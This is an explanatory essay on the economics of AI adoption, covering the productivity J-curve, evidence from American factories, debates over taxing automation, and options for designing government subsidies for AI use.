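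### The productivity J-curve

A firm can learn valuable lessons early on, even if its productivity figures look bad at first. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that poor early figures are common with general-purpose technologies, which are useful across the economy, keep improving and lead to further inventions. Factories, for example, took about a generation to benefit fully from electricity because they had to change their layout.

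A workshop with ten employees might make goods worth $1 million a year. If one employee spends a year organising records and writing procedures for a new AI system, and output falls to $900,000, measured productivity drops by 10%. But the workshop's accounts omit the value of the organised records and procedures. If they are worth $100,000, its true output hasn't fallen.

The next year all ten employees go back to making goods, and with the AI they make $1.05 million worth. Measured productivity is now 5% higher than at the start. That overstates the gain, because it treats the $100,000 of earlier work as free. On a graph, the fall and later rise look like a J.

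Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the size of this hidden investment by comparing companies' stock market value with the value of their recorded assets. If investors pay more than the recorded assets are worth, they may be paying partly for skills and procedures. They may also be paying for market power, or be too optimistic.

In this model the fall in productivity is a measurement error. McElheran and colleagues found signs of real losses in American factories as well. They compared productivity in three ways, each time estimating the effect of one standard deviation more AI use (roughly the typical difference between a plant and the average):

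| Comparison | Difference in productivity |
|---|---|
| Plants in 2021, adjusting for many other differences | −1.3% |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | about −2% |
| Plants whose AI use depended on having the expertise | −44% |

The last estimate relies on managers' answers about whether they lacked AI expertise. It assumes that this expertise affects productivity only through the plant's use of AI, which is doubtful because a manager who has never considered AI may not report a lack of expertise. The estimate also implies a loss of about $11 million a year, as much as the average plant's entire profit. All three methods show an initial loss, but 44% is hard to believe.

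Still, the group it describes matters for a subsidy, which can only change the decisions of undecided firms. These plants, about 3% of the sample, were undecided enough for expertise to determine whether they used AI. Firms that would use AI anyway probably gain more from it, just as firms that buy robots at full price gain more from robots. But cheaper software might attract different plants than expertise did.

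Using the same method, McElheran and colleagues found that AI led plants to hold more half-finished goods, buy more robots and employ fewer people. The losses were largest at plants at least 25 years old. About half of the loss at these plants came from abandoning useful management routines, such as telling workers the production targets and having them review performance figures, and a discount on AI would not prevent that.

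Firms that used more AI in 2017 had faster growth in sales, employment and labour productivity by 2021. This fits the upward part of the J-curve, but the data cover only firms that survived, and they predate generative AI. An office that uses a chatbot to draft letters may lose hardly anything at first, while a factory that connects AI to its machines will still need to reorganise.

An evaluation that ends after a year can therefore miss the benefits of an AI subsidy. But supporters of any disappointing programme can cite the J-curve and say that the gains are still to come. The Finnish study followed firms for ten years, about five of those years after they applied, and found no clear gain in productivity. A government should decide before a programme starts when it expects to see results.

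### Skills, organisations and national power

Some supporters of AI diffusion want to do more than help individual firms. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology widely, even if others invented it. A large supply of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to many industries lets it do this. In the late nineteenth century, Germany excelled at chemistry, but the United States spread machine tools and mechanical engineering more widely and became the leading economy. A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics and some kinds of chip, but the United States spread computing further.

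Ding argues against an older view, found in George Modelski and William Thompson's *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996), that countries rise by dominating the most important new industries. There are too few historical cases to settle the matter. The United States also had a huge home market and plenty of natural resources, so its engineers may explain only part of its rise.

Another objection is that AI may not behave like earlier technologies. If AI can improve itself by doing AI research, a small lead in the best models could quickly become decisive, however slowly firms in other countries adopt them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take this possibility seriously. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. But Kapoor et al. expect AI to keep improving quickly, so that result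 may soon be out of date.

Kapoor and colleagues nevertheless expect the pace of AI's effects to be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by what the models can do. AI may discover drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They want governments to look for ways to speed up such steps, whereas critics of AI often only point to the delay. Two of them had earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Their view of AI's pace is a forecast, but the factory evidence gives it some support.

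If Ding or Kapoor and colleagues are right, cheaper AI subscriptions won't achieve much by themselves. Ding's argument supports training large numbers of people, while the argument by Kapoor and colleagues supports changing the rules and routines that slow AI's effects. Japan led in robots in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States economically.

### Should governments tax automation instead?

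Some economists think tax systems already encourage too much automation. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25.5 to 33.5%, but equipment and software at about 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform.

The problem is clearest for a job that is barely worth automating. Suppose the job costs a firm $40,000 a year, of which 30% is tax, so the worker receives $28,000. A machine can do it for $38,000, almost none of it tax, so the firm saves $2,000 by buying the machine. If the worker moves to an equally productive job, the country gains too. If the worker ends up unemployed, the country has spent nearly $38,000 to free up time that the worker was willing to sell for $28,000.

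Acemoglu and colleagues would ideally tax labour less and capital more, which in their model raises employment by 4% and welfare by 0.4%. If that isn't possible, they propose a tax of about 10% on automating tasks that people still do relatively well. They don't want to tax all robots, and would often subsidise machines for tasks that machines do much better than people.

Lawrence Katz, in a comment published with the study, doubted that tax officials could tell these tasks apart. He also cited French evidence that automation increased employment in industries with foreign competitors. A second commentator, Eric Zwick, questioned the study's assumption that the supply of capital rises by only 0.65% when investors keep 1% more of their return. Earlier research he cited suggested a rise of 6 to 14%. If investors respond that strongly, taxing capital more heavily would do much more harm.

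The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that the argument leaves out the useful work people can do after a machine takes over their old task. This is a fair point about workers who find such work, but the model is mainly about those who don't.

ITIF, the think tank that favours incentives for adoption, thinks the danger to jobs is exaggerated. The Korea Times' *Don’t tax the robot*, a 2025 column by ITIF's Robert Atkinson and Kim Se-jin, argues that the savings from automation become higher wages, higher profits or lower prices, and that people spend this money on other things, which creates new jobs. South Korea's working-age population is shrinking, so slower automation would leave it with fewer resources to support the old. Atkinson and Kim would reward firms that adopt AI while keeping or adding jobs, but much of that money would go to firms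 that were growing anyway.

In their 2026 column, Castro and Kim also reject the idea that AI will soon destroy the tax base. According to an ITIF model they cite, labour's share of income would have to fall from 57% to 52% in a single year for tax revenue to drop. But Acemoglu and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on falling revenue, because a tax system can encourage wasteful automation even while revenue is rising.

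Theoretical models give conflicting answers:

- In Nakatani and Miyamoto, in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, the best long-run robot tax is zero, because a tax discourages investment. Total welfare can rise in their model even while displaced workers become worse off.
- *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider manual jobs.
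- According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a tax on capital reduces inequality in the short run if the government pays the proceeds to everyone. Spending them on an AI subsidy would increase inequality instead.

The evidence on subsidised machinery is more reassuring, since the machinery raised employment in Finland, Britain and the United States. But *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions a study suggesting that South Korea's cut to its tax credit may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs, although the estimated rise in employment was small. AI may also replace more work than a new machine tool does.

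The tax argument is somewhat different for AI subscriptions, because a firm can't claim accelerated depreciation on them. But the firm doesn't pay payroll tax on the subscription fee, so AI still has a tax advantage over an employee.

Despite their differences, neither side makes a strong case for a large discount for every firm that uses AI. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the tasks that such a discount would automate are the ones with the least to gain. Castro and Kim want corporate taxes to treat all technologies alike, and would pay for training and wage insurance to help workers adjust. (Atkinson and Kim's proposed tax credits, 10% in general and 25% for "national strategic technologies", are harder to reconcile with that.)

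### Designing a subsidy for AI use

A government that still wants to subsidise AI use can learn something from the robot programmes about how to do it, but the evidence is much better for some designs than for others:

| Design | Best available evidence | Strength for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low subsidy rates | Ma's model, with small gains at 10% and losses at 20% | Weak |
| Aid for firms that can't borrow | British grants created jobs only at small firms | Moderate |
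| Training and advice | An experiment with management advice in Indian factories | Moderate |
| No preference for local suppliers | The higher prices that Chinese city rules allowed | Weak |
| Payment for verified use | Idle robots in East Germany | Weak |
| Security conditions | None from robot programmes | Reasoning only |
| Choosing recipients at random | Long experience with randomised trials | Strong, but only for learning what works |

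Low subsidy rates leave most of the cost with the buyer, so the buyer has a reason to refuse useless software. They make sense for large projects but not for ordinary subscriptions, because a 10% subsidy on a $30 monthly subscription is worth $3 a month, which is hardly worth claiming.

**Firms that can't borrow** may need a loan more than a discount. If productivity falls before it rises, they need enough cash to get through the fall as well as to pay for the AI. A public loan at a normal interest rate would also attract few firms that could borrow elsewhere, so less of the money would go to firms that would have bought AI anyway. A firm's size is only a rough guide to whether it can borrow, since many small firms have no trouble doing so.

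**Training and advice** address the problems that McElheran and colleagues found in older factories. Their paper cites a field experiment in India by Bloom and colleagues, in which improving management by one standard deviation raised a factory's productivity by about 60%. That experiment wasn't about AI, and there are no comparable results for the German advice centres. Subsidising training also makes economic sense because employees can take general AI skills to a competitor, so their employer may spend too little on teaching them.

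**A preference for local suppliers** is riskier for AI than for robots. In a country without a leading AI developer, such a preference could leave firms with a much weaker product. Model rankings also change within months, so a list of approved models soon goes out of date. China's robot makers grew under such rules, though it's unclear how much the rules helped. A government that wants its own AI industry can pay developers directly, which at least makes the cost visible.

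Paying subsidies only for verified use makes it harder to help firms that are short of cash, because the money arrives late. One compromise is to pay half of the subsidy when the system starts work and the rest a year later, if the firm still uses the system for the agreed task and has renewed the contract at full price.

**Security conditions** matter more for AI agents than for most robots because an agent may need permission to read a firm's email and pay its bills. If a programme gives thousands of small firms the same agent, they all get the same weaknesses. Officials could require firms to limit what an agent can access, keep a record of its actions and have a person approve payments. Rules on use like these would also leave firms more choice than the short list of approved products that put off British firms.

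**Random allocation** is fairly easy when a programme has more suitable applicants than it can fund. Officials can reject the bad applications first, then draw lots if, say, 1,000 firms qualify and the budget covers 500. The winners and losers should then be alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured, which no robot study could guarantee. If firms' sales growth typically varies by 30 percentage points, comparing 500 winners with 500 losers would estimate the effect to within about four points. Officials would need to follow both groups for several years, preferably through tax records so that failed firms don't drop out of the results.

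A lottery could also test whether subsidies benefit firms that don't receive them. Officials could fund a large share of applicants in some randomly chosen districts and a small share in others. If unfunded firms did better in the districts where more applicants were funded, the case for a subsidy would be much stronger than it is now.
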